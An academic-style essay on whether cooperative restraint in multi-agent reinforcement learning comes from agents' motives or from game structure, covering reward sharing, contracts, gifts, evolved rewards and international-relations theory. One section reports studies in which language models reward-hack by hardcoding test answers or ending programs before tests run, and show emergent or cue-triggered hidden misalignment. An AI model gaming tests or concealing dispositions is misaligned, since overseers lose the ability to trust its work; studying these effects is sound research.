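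Sutton and Barto don't claim that only one boundary between agent and environment is correct. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and whether there is any reason besides convenience to prefer one answer.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, consider the usual picture of reinforcement learning seriously misleading for anyone trying to relate it to animal motivation. They divide the environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, which computes the reward signal. In an earlier paper of the same name, Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004) put the animal's motivational system in the internal part and argue that it should not need redesigning for each new problem. That is close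 to the definition of a motive as something an agent carries from one situation to another.

Where the reward is computed does not show whether an agent has a social motive. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside it, including the signal for food, which depends on how hungry it is. A villager who receives wood under a contract also needs something inside that makes wood rewarding. The difference is in what triggers the signal. An altruist's internal environment produces reward when a neighbour gains wood, while a selfish party to the contract is rewarded when it receives the wood itself. The learning algorithm receives only the signal, so it works the same way whatever the source.

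Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change a description without changing any behaviour. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example with two equally common situations and a single action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner's input is too coarse to tell the situations apart. If the coarsening is part of the agent, the environment has two states, worth 1 and 0. If it is part of the environment, there is one state, worth 0.5 on average. The learner does the same thing under both descriptions, yet a standard theorem guarantees it a reward of at least 0.5 under one and only −0.5 under the other. Jiang's example concerns what the agent observes, but moving an other-regarding term from the agent to the environment similarly changes what we call the environment's reward without changing the training.

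Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency itself. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame. For example, without a principle for ruling out such goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

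Even if Abel and colleagues are right, their view helps the sceptic less than it may seem. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the track, but it is definite in each case. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose a frame by how well it explains and predicts. To separate motives from structure, we can draw the boundary between what leaves with an agent when it is replaced and what stays behind. Given that boundary, the two readings of reward sharing lead to different predictions.

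### What separates a preference from a contract

One difference is who holds the resources afterwards, as in the table above. This difference can arise only in an environment where agents can hold something. In Commons Harvest, an apple disappears when an agent eats it, so an exchange of rewards changes only the numbers that the algorithms receive. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly criticizes research on gifts between agents for treating the gifts as reward signals and not as transfers of things that the recipient needs for its task.

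Agents built on language models do exchange chips in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). They negotiate a contract before play begins, and when a player attempts a move that it covers, the program transfers the promised chips. If the player who owes them has too few, that player's score drops to zero. Such a contract can therefore fail because a player is short of chips, but an agent can care about its neighbour even when neither owns anything.

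A preference can also go wrong by misjudging how the other agent is doing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to other agents' observations and actions, which it receives during training, and uses the results in an ordinary other-regarding term. If the agents have different tastes, the agent estimates what it would have enjoyed in the other's place. A contractual share, by contrast, comes out of what the other agent actually earned.

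Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in Cleanup, Commons Harvest and a third game without ever seeing each other's rewards. In Cleanup, those averse to inequality earned more as a group than similar agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents that could see the true rewards earned a higher total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The reward term in this method is much easier to read as a preference than a formula an experimenter applies from outside, because each agent computes the term from its own experience and no one has to pay for it.

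The readings also differ over who can cancel the term. Neither an altruist nor a party to a binding contract can cancel it at will, so Sutton and Barto's rule puts altruistic concern and contractual obligation on the same side of the agent-environment boundary. But the parties to a contract can usually release each other, and a contract that depends on a court ends in practice if the court stops enforcing it, whereas ending an altruist's concern requires someone to change the altruist. In the 2025 reward-exchange experiments, only the experimenters could change $s$, so this test favours neither reading.

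The two readings also differ when an agent meets new partners, because an altruist cares about whoever is nearby, while a contract binds only those who signed it. A tax on felled wood stays in the village and applies to anyone who moves in, so it is part of the game's structure. The opportunity to make binding contracts is also part of the structure, but a particular private contract results from how the agents used that opportunity and lapses when one of the parties leaves.

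By this test, Baker's "social preferences" are part of the episode rather than motives of the agent, because the program redraws them every episode and gives the agents noisy information about them. This let Baker test the trained agents in the original game, where each agent received only its own reward and was given that information.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 2, 0 and −2, agents trained only on selfish rewards settled on constant defection. Agents trained with shared rewards still cooperated with each other after the sharing stopped, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Uncertainty during training was important, because this reciprocity never emerged when the agents trained with fully equal sharing and no uncertainty.

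In a version with three players, one agent watched the others play and met one of them only in the last round. It usually defected if it had seen the other player always defect, and cooperated more with one that had always cooperated. A repeated game can reward reciprocity even among selfish players, so the agents may have learned a strategy that works well on extrinsic rewards alone. These results therefore don't show that the agents had kept any concern for each other.

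Finally, the two readings differ in whether a self-interested agent would accept the term. Willis and colleagues object in their 2023 paper that added social rewards often have no source, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them. The one-sided example supports their objection. If neither agent shares, both defect and each gets 1. Under the contract, each ends up with 2.5, so both have reason to sign. If agent 1 instead acquires concern for agent 2, its own extrinsic reward falls from 1 to 0, so a selfish agent would refuse.

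The same calculation shows how much of its reward agent 2 would be willing to give up. Agent 1 cooperates with a defector if the share $\rho$ is above 1/4, Hashidate's cut-off for this game. Agent 2 then keeps $5(1-\rho)$, which is more than 1 if the share is below 4/5. Any share between these limits leaves both agents better off than mutual defection, and agent 2 would prefer one just above 1/4.

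Consent is less certain in other games. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken with T = 4 and R = 3, a player who expects the other to cooperate would be foolish to sign a contract that leads to mutual cooperation, because defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Whether a contract is acceptable can thus depend on what the players believe about each other. It can also depend on who proposes the terms. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language-model agents in social dilemmas, cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that players will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by unilaterally committing to side payments. The one-sided contract above has the same limitation, since agent 2 pays for agent 1's cooperation and keeps defecting. In *CoopEval*, each agent proposes a contract and the group votes on the proposals.

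### Gifts and learned incentives

Games in which agents can reward each other as they play fall between a fixed preference and a binding contract. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) added a gift action to a version of Commons Harvest with ten agents. Each gift was worth 1, split equally among the other agents within range. In one version, the giver lost as much as it gave. In another, each agent had a budget of 40 per episode that it could spend only on gifts. In a third, each agent earned one unit of gift budget for every two apples it collected. Gifts from a budget increase the group's total reward without reducing the giver's, so they need a source outside the group, like a government subsidy.

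Gifts made much difference only when the giver lost something by giving them. Agents without gifts and agents with gift budgets both went through a long period of stripping the apple patches, roughly from training episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents that gave at a loss avoided most of this collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. Generosity was not the only reason. These agents also started using their beams earlier to remove each other from play, which helped protect the apples by leaving fewer agents free to eat them. In every version, the group ended up with about the same number of agents active at a time.

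Adding a gift action changes the game's structure, because any agent that enters the game can use it. Whether an agent gives depends on what it wants and expects. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that selfish players never give in a pure equilibrium of a game played once if gifts come out of their own reward. A player who reduces its gift by 1 is better off by 1, whatever the others do. The original pure equilibria therefore remain, without gifts.

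Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Wang and colleagues used a Stag Hunt with the same payoffs as Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest game and a loss of 2, 6 or 10 for hunting alone. If a lone hunter loses 6 but receives a gift of 5 from the forager, it loses only 1 and has less reason to give up hunting. In their experiments, the option of giving made selfish agents more likely to end up hunting together, after which they no longer needed gifts. Wang and colleagues present gifts as less demanding than prosocial rewards, since nobody has to make the agents care about others.

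An ordinary learning agent has difficulty learning that rewarding others benefits it, because the recipient may need many episodes to change its behaviour. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this by giving each agent a second component, an incentive function, which sets how much it rewards the others for their actions. The agent adjusts this function by calculating how the rewards it gives will change what the recipients learn, and how that will affect its own extrinsic reward.

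Their simplest game has two agents and a locked door. An agent earns 10 for leaving through the door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever, which loses the lever-puller 1. If the agent who leaves gives the lever-puller 2, the lever-puller gains 1 overall and the agent who leaves keeps 8. Agents with incentive functions consistently solved games of this kind, and in Cleanup they found a nearly optimal division of labour. *History Matters* (2026) trained two Q-learners that took turns being able to help each other. They learned to help at every opportunity when they could transfer money, and to refuse when they could not.

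For the recipient in Yang and colleagues' game, the incentive is part of the situation. For the giver, it is a learned, self-interested disposition that it would carry into another game. The incentive is not an other-regarding term, because it depends on what the recipient does and not on what the recipient earns. Yang and colleagues count the cost of the incentive when training the giver's incentive function, but not when training its other actions. Whether the giver bears that cost therefore depends on whether one counts the incentive function as part of the agent.

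*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) combines both readings in one method. Its title refers to altruism and empathy, but its formula is a transfer in which each agent divides its reward between itself and the others, and loses what it gives away. Each agent sets its own shares according to its estimated relationship with each of the others, and can change them at every step.

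| Arrangement | Who gives something up | Who can stop it | What happens with new partners | Would a selfish agent take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic preference | Nobody, unless the altruist acts on it | Whoever can change the agent | The agent brings it along | Usually not |
| Binding contract | Each party that hands over a share | The parties together, or the enforcer | They must sign a new one | Yes, if it expects to gain |
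| Gift from own reward | The giver | The giver, at any step | The option stays with the game | Only if others will respond |
| Gift from a budget | An outside source | The giver, at any step | The option stays with the game | Yes, since it costs nothing |
| Learned incentive | The giver, through its incentive function | The giver, by learning | The giver brings it along | Yes, if the response is worth the cost |

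Premise 4 is therefore true of a reward formula but false of most arrangements the formula could describe. Anyone who can see the holdings, the terms and the next partner can tell a preference from a contract. The sceptic has a stronger case with experiments in which none of this is visible. If the experimenter sets the shares, nothing changes hands, and the agents never meet anyone new, "preference" and "contract" are two names for the same training run. Even where the other facts favour calling the formula a preference, that word implies that the agent wants what the added term rewards, and so far only premise 5 supports that.

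## Motives as products of training and selection

The sceptic's premise 5 equates the training reward with the agent's motive. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses a cause with its effect. Reward shapes what an agent ends up pursuing, which may be something other than reward.

### What a reward does to a policy

The update rule in policy-based learning shows how reward and goal can separate. After an agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

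$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the total training reward from that step onwards and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient gives the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and $G_t$ scales the step. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and gives the agent a 50% chance of leaving the last apple in a patch. The agent leaves it, and a neighbour's later meal brings the agent a training reward of 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameter rises to 0.025 and the chance of leaving the apple rises to about 50.6%. A reward of 0.5 from the agent's own eating would have had the same effect. Reward enters this rule only as a multiplier, and the policy can run without reward once training ends.

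Turner gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting trash in a can. Each reward strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, which probably concerned trash and cans. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. A robot that cares about trash would not qualify. If it discovered a button that delivered reward directly, it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to care about buttons.

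Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but few people make fitness their aim.

The same ambiguity affects other-regarding terms. An agent in Commons Harvest that trains on half of its neighbour's reward might come to want its neighbour to eat. It might instead learn never to take the last apple in a patch, or to keep away from other agents, and collect much the same training reward. Only the first is concern for others. If premise 5 were literally true and the agent wanted the training reward itself, it still wouldn't be concerned for its neighbour, because it would let the neighbour starve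 if that increased the reward.

### When an agent might pursue the reward itself

Several researchers objected in the comments on the essay. Paul Christiano argued that when the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended task, an agent that understands its situation and does whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than one that just tries to complete the task, so training should favour it. Lukas Finnveden added that small differences may always exist when people supply the reward, since an agent can nearly always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly.

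This objection is weaker in the grid games. The program computes the other-regarding term from the apples that agents actually eat, so an agent that wants the reward does as well in training as one that wants its neighbour to eat. For the same reason, we cannot infer from the training reward which of the two motives an agent learned.

Steve Byrnes preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, completing the task and getting reward usually coincide, and the agent might come to want either or both. Its wants then partly determine what it experiences next.

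Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that an agent that plans can pursue reward. To foresee how an experience will change it, the agent must have a model of its future, and it can use the same model to foresee reward. Turner replied that people learned to avoid vices long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain. In September 2023, however, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a learned model of the world.

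That limit matters because premise 5 is much closer to the truth for some algorithms than for others. A planner that scores imagined futures by their predicted reward pursues something like the training reward, though its predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A Q-learner also chooses actions by their estimated future reward, and its policy becomes optimal for the reward if it tries every action in every state often enough and the environment doesn't change. Turner argues that realistic agents never explore as thoroughly as such convergence theorems require; a person, for example, can decline to try cocaine even though it would be rewarding.

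Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to be reinforced, and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022. But Turner distinguishes such pursuit from the common practice of exploiting badly written tests. A model that hardcodes the expected answers has found an unintended way to get a high score, but this does not establish that the score is its goal.

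None of these objections restores the identity between reward and motive that the sceptic needs. They concern which goals training is likely to produce, an empirical question whose answer differs between algorithms. Even when an agent's training reward includes an other-regarding term, whether the agent acquires an other-regarding motive has to be established separately.

### Moral rewards in one game, tested in others

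In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. It played mostly against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's previous move. In the prompt, they showed the model the payoffs and the previous round, labelled the two actions "action1" and "action2", and never mentioned cooperation.

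One version of the model trained on its own payoff and learned to defect. A "utilitarian" version trained on the sum of both players' payoffs and learned to cooperate. A "deontological" version ignored payoffs and received a penalty of 3 whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated, and it soon stopped doing this almost entirely. Each version trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs.

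The deontological reward is the same for cooperation and defection after a partner has defected. During training, the model still developed a general tendency to cooperate, which the reward had not encouraged.

Tennant and colleagues then gave the trained models four new games, with new action names and a partner that moved at random. If the utilitarian model had learned to want a high joint payoff, it should have changed its behaviour when the payoffs changed. The table below gives the joint payoff per round that this model could expect from each action, calculated from the games' payoff matrices.

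| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, a model that maximized the total payoff would do the same, and in Bach or Stravinsky both actions are equally good. Only Defective Coordination distinguishes maximizing the total from a habit of cooperating, and there the model chose the action that gave a quarter of the available total. Selfishness doesn't explain that choice either, because defecting would have raised the model's own expected payoff from 0.5 to 2 a round.

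Some of the learning was tied to the actions' names rather than their meanings. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the names they had learned to choose, so the selfish model looked highly moral and the moral models looked worse. The main test used new names, "action3" and "action4", but these came in the same numerical order as the old ones, so the models may have matched them up. When the prompt described cleaning a shared house and gave no payoff table, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training.

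The deontological model did better. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and it usually defected after a defection, so it was responding to its partner rather than repeating one action. Its reward was based on a rule about conduct, and it seems to have learned something close to that rule. The utilitarian model's reward depended on the consequences for both players, but the model learned conduct that had produced good consequences in one game.

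*MoralReason* (2025), a later attempt to train moral decisions, argues that the training and test games in this study were too similar to prove that the moral framework had generalised. The results for Defective Coordination support a stronger criticism of the utilitarian model, since changing four payoffs was enough to make its behaviour stop matching its supposed goal.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a related problem with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples came from two explicit utility functions, one selfish and one with a moral component. A small set of examples substantially changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but both agents sometimes acted suboptimally given their own stated beliefs about the other player. Even the selfish agent frequently offered equal splits in an ultimatum game. Those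 offers could still be consistent with selfishness, because a selfish player who expects low offers to be rejected should make a generous one, as in Weibull's bargaining game.

### The same behaviour under different descriptions

Experiments on inoculation prompting suggest that agents can learn the same behaviour from the same reward but have different motives, which would mean that the reward is not itself the motive. In these experiments, researchers add an instruction during training that requests or permits an undesirable behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards.

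In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts gave no further instructions, the model learned both habits. When the prompts for the same answers also said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

The technique also works on harmful behaviour. Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Instructing the models during training to act as "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, though they still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such benefit. Tan and colleagues propose that the right instruction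 makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In a parallel paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the instruction that best elicits the unwanted behaviour.

Both of those studies used imitation. Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Shallow Beliefs*, so their experiment tests premise 5 more directly. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a set of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still collect the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected answers. In some runs, the researchers also told the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

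By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Jose and Stastny then measured the models' behavior in other scenarios, including one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role. They averaged ten such measures into a misalignment score. Models that cheated under the ordinary prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

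The reward function and the behaviour it rewarded were the same under both prompts. The added sentence is information, and therefore part of the structure of the training situation, but the later scenarios were the same for all the models, so by then the difference had to be in the models themselves. Golechha and colleagues also replicated the emergent misalignment, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. The effect evidently depends on details that nobody has fully identified.

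Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the permissive attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended its view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run with the ordinary prompt. The values it professed did not reliably predict what it would learn from the same reward.

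Inoculation may also hide a disposition without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so and to be truthful about everything else. When they restored the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second figure is more relevant here, because agents in reinforcement learning usually learn from their own behaviour. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 25% of the time when asked to answer in the form of a Python string.

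What these models learned carried over to other situations, as a motive must, but it affected their behavior only when certain cues were present. An agent that learned restraint from an other-regarding reward could likewise spare apples only when the screen looks like Commons Harvest.

### Selecting the reward function

So far a designer has chosen the reward. In animals, evolution shaped the internal environment that produces reward signals, and Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, imitated this process in Cleanup and Harvest. (They are a different team from the one that studied gifting in Stag Hunt.)

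Their system works on two timescales. On the fast one, each agent's policy network learns by reinforcement from its extrinsic reward plus an added term,

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains a fading record of every agent's recent extrinsic rewards, with agent $i$'s own record first, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ form a small reward network, which the agent cannot change by learning. Depending on the weights, another agent's meal may raise, lower or have no effect on the reward that the network gives agent $i$.

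On the slow timescale, evolution changes the weights. Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each episode of 1,000 steps. After an initial period of learning, the program copied the more successful networks over the less successful ones and occasionally changed a weight by 0.1. It measured success by extrinsic return, which was the apples an agent collected minus penalties from fines. Selection therefore acted on the added term only indirectly, through the extrinsic return agents earned after learning from it.

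The crucial choice was whose return determined which reward networks survived. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which survived according to that agent's return. In another, all five agents in an episode shared a reward network drawn from a separate population, and it survived according to the group's total return. The agents' policy networks still competed on individual returns.

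| Choice of partners | Reward network | What selects the reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | Total return about 0 | Total return about 400 |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better | Moderately better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | – | No better | No better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high | Very high |
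| Random | Shared by the group | The group's total return | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, the group gets a total of 400 when all the agents collect apples as fast as they can. The shared networks did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed and tuned by hand. They worked best when the added term depended on the agents' recent rewards. A version that used the rewards agents expected to receive was less stable, probably because it was useless until the agents could predict well.

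A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why selection on individual returns failed with random partners. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators in the population. If partners meet at random, a cooperator earns $3x$ on average and a defector earns $1+4x$, which is always more. Now suppose that each player meets its own type with probability $q$ and a random partner otherwise. Cooperators then do better whenever

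$$3q - 1 > (1-q)\,x$$

which holds for every $x$ if $q$ is above 1/2. A shared reward network has a similar effect by other means. Pairs that share a cooperative disposition earn 6 between them and pairs that share a selfish one earn 2, so selection on the total favours the cooperative disposition, even though a lone cooperator would do badly in a selfish pair.

The rewards that evolved under selection for group return also depended on the game, and were not simply equal to group return. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights in the best shared networks fell to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues infer that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to object to overharvesting.

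What an agent wants can therefore differ from what selection favours in two ways. The evolved reward can differ from the return used to select it, and the learned policy may pursue something other than the evolved reward. Wang and colleagues made the second distinction slightly less clear by letting agents observe their latest extrinsic and added rewards. Because reward was also an input to the policy, these agents could have learned to respond to the signal itself.

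### Relative gains as an effect of the threat of force

International relations scholars have also disputed whether to assume motives or explain them. Around 1990, neoliberal institutionalists, who emphasise how institutions help states cooperate, assumed that states care mainly about absolute gains, or how much they themselves get. Structural realists were more pessimistic about cooperation because they assumed that states care mainly about relative gains, or how much they get in comparison with other states.

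In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) observed that scholars generally traced this disagreement to different assumptions about what states prefer. He instead built a game in which the constraints on states determine how much they appear to care about relative gains. States in the model want only absolute gains, but one state may be able to use a relative advantage to attack another successfully. Cooperation therefore has poor prospects when states would lose little by fighting and becomes feasible when they would lose a lot.

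A simplified example, with numbers that are not Powell's, shows the mechanism. States A and B each care only about having as much wealth as possible. Without a trade agreement, each has 1. With an agreement, A has 4 and B has 2. Either state may then attack at a cost of $c$ to itself. The richer state always wins and takes everything, and if they are equally rich, each has an even chance of winning.

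| Cost of attacking | What A gets by keeping the peace | What A gets by attacking | What B is left with under the agreement | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Refuse |

If B refuses, it keeps its 1, because neither state gains by attacking. Each would have an even chance of winning a total of 2 and would lose some wealth by fighting. When fighting uses up little wealth, B turns down an agreement that would double its wealth, because A would gain even more from it. B would accept an equal division of 2 each, since neither side could then profit from an attack. A would like to promise not to attack, but under anarchy nobody can enforce the promise.

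An observer might mistake B's refusal of the agreement for envy. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a state that dislikes being behind would value the agreement at $2 - 2\delta$ and refuse it whenever $\delta$ exceeds 0.5. Raising the cost of attacking to 3 would distinguish B from an envious state, because B would then accept the agreement while the envious state would still refuse it.

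A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares Powell's approach to the economics of firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it faces competition or holds a monopoly, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. Realists and institutionalists instead changed their assumptions about what states wanted, then argued over those assumptions. According to the post, Powell's later review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, adds that both sides had mistaken effects for causes, because how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment.

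The post also follows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in arguing that all gains are relative when states bargain over something divisible, such as territory. If two states divide a fixed amount $K$ into shares $r_i$ and $r_j$, then state $i$'s lead is $r_i - r_j = 2r_i - K$, which grows with its share. A state that wants a bigger share therefore ranks the possible divisions in the same order as one that wants a bigger lead, so its choices between divisions can't reveal which it wants.

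Even when agents have a real desire for relative gains, its effects depend on the structure of the game. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that this desire impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If two states each gain 2 from an agreement, neither gains relative to the other, but both gain relative to a third state that was left out.

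### Intermediate causes

Powell's model suggests an argument that would help the sceptic even without premise 5. If structure explains why agents have their motives, then structure is the real cause of their restraint, and the motives only transmit its effect.

This argument is persuasive in the case of relative gains because B never wanted relative gains for their own sake. It wanted wealth and correctly judged that A's advantage was dangerous, so its apparent concern for relative gains disappears once the danger is gone. But both states' desire for wealth is still among the causes. If A valued B's wealth as much as its own, it would not attack even at a cost of 1, because the war would reduce their combined wealth from 6 to 5. B could then safely accept the agreement. Cheap force prevents cooperation only between states with certain wants, and a model that holds those wants fixed cannot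 show that they make no difference.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, selection produced a real concern for others, at least in the agents' reward. Pairing cooperators with cooperators was highly effective when agents had reward networks that selection could modify, but it had no effect when they lacked them. Selection therefore reduced selfish behaviour by changing what the agents found rewarding. The agents' motives still caused their behaviour, even though selection produced those motives. If having a prior cause disqualified motives as causes, it would also disqualify structure, since the rules of a fishery and the absence of a world government have histories too.

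The argument also conflates the structure of the game with the structure of selection. Agents with individual and shared reward networks played Cleanup under the same rules and met partners at random, so the apples, the river and the available actions cannot explain why one group cleaned and the other did not. The groups differed in the rule that determined which reward networks survived from one generation to the next. That selection happened in the agents' past, so it can influence a later episode only through its lasting effects on them.

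The sceptic has a stronger case when a motive adjusts immediately and completely to the current situation, because anyone who knew the situation could then predict the agents' behaviour without knowing what they wanted. Trained and evolved dispositions usually adjust more slowly. The utilitarian language model kept cooperating in a game where cooperation helped nobody, and only its history in another game explains why.

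## Testing motives and structure by changing one at a time

Experimenters usually find the cause of something by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. To find the cause of restraint this way, they need a material game, a boundary between the agent and its situation, and a measure of restraint, such as the number of patches in Commons Harvest that still have apples when an episode ends.

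Let $Y(a,g)$ be the average value of that measure when agents of type $a$ play under rules $g$. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are selfish and caring agents, and $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the original and altered rules, then

$$\text{effect of the agents} = Y(a_1,g_0)-Y(a_0,g_0), \qquad \text{effect of the rules} = Y(a_0,g_1)-Y(a_0,g_0)$$

Both changes produce a new effective game, but their results can differ.

The answer also depends on how many agents the experimenter replaces. If only one agent changes, the others are part of the situation it faces. Timing matters too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes made before agents choose their policies, to which the agents can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which they cannot. Suppose that agents trained without a fine always defect. They will keep defecting if a designer introduces a fine after training, but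 may learn to cooperate if the designer introduces the same fine before training.

### Concern for others combined with a fine

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one experimenter replaces the selfish players with players whose concern weight is 0.3. Another keeps the selfish players but subtracts 0.9 from the extrinsic reward of anyone who defects. A third makes both changes.

| Players | Rules | T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Gain from defecting on a defector | Effective game |
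|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No fine | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Concern of 0.3 | No fine | 3.5, 3, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| Selfish | Fine of 0.9 | 4.1, 3, 0.1, 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Concern of 0.3 | Fine of 0.9 | 2.87, 3, 0.1, 1.23 | −0.13 | −1.13 | Cooperation dominates |

In the last row, a player who defects on a cooperator has 4.1 left after the fine. Weighted at 70%, this counts as 2.87, just below the 3 the player would get by cooperating. The fine reduces a selfish player's gain from defecting by 0.9 but a caring player's by only 0.63, because the caring player gives less weight to its own losses.

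Suppose we count restraint as present if cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. Neither concern nor the fine produces restraint alone, but together they do. If we add them one at a time, restraint appears only with the second, so whichever we add second seems responsible for the whole effect. If we start with both and remove either, restraint disappears, so each seems fully responsible. These comparisons have definite results, but we cannot use them to determine how much of the restraint was due to each change.

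We could divide the credit using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a coalition's gains among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and here it gives half the credit to concern and half to the fine. Any rule that treats the two factors alike and distributes all the credit would do the same. But this convention can hide important differences. With a concern weight of 0.5 and a fine of 2.5, the Shapley value again gives each factor half the credit, even though either factor alone would now make cooperation dominant, so we could remove one and keep the restraint.

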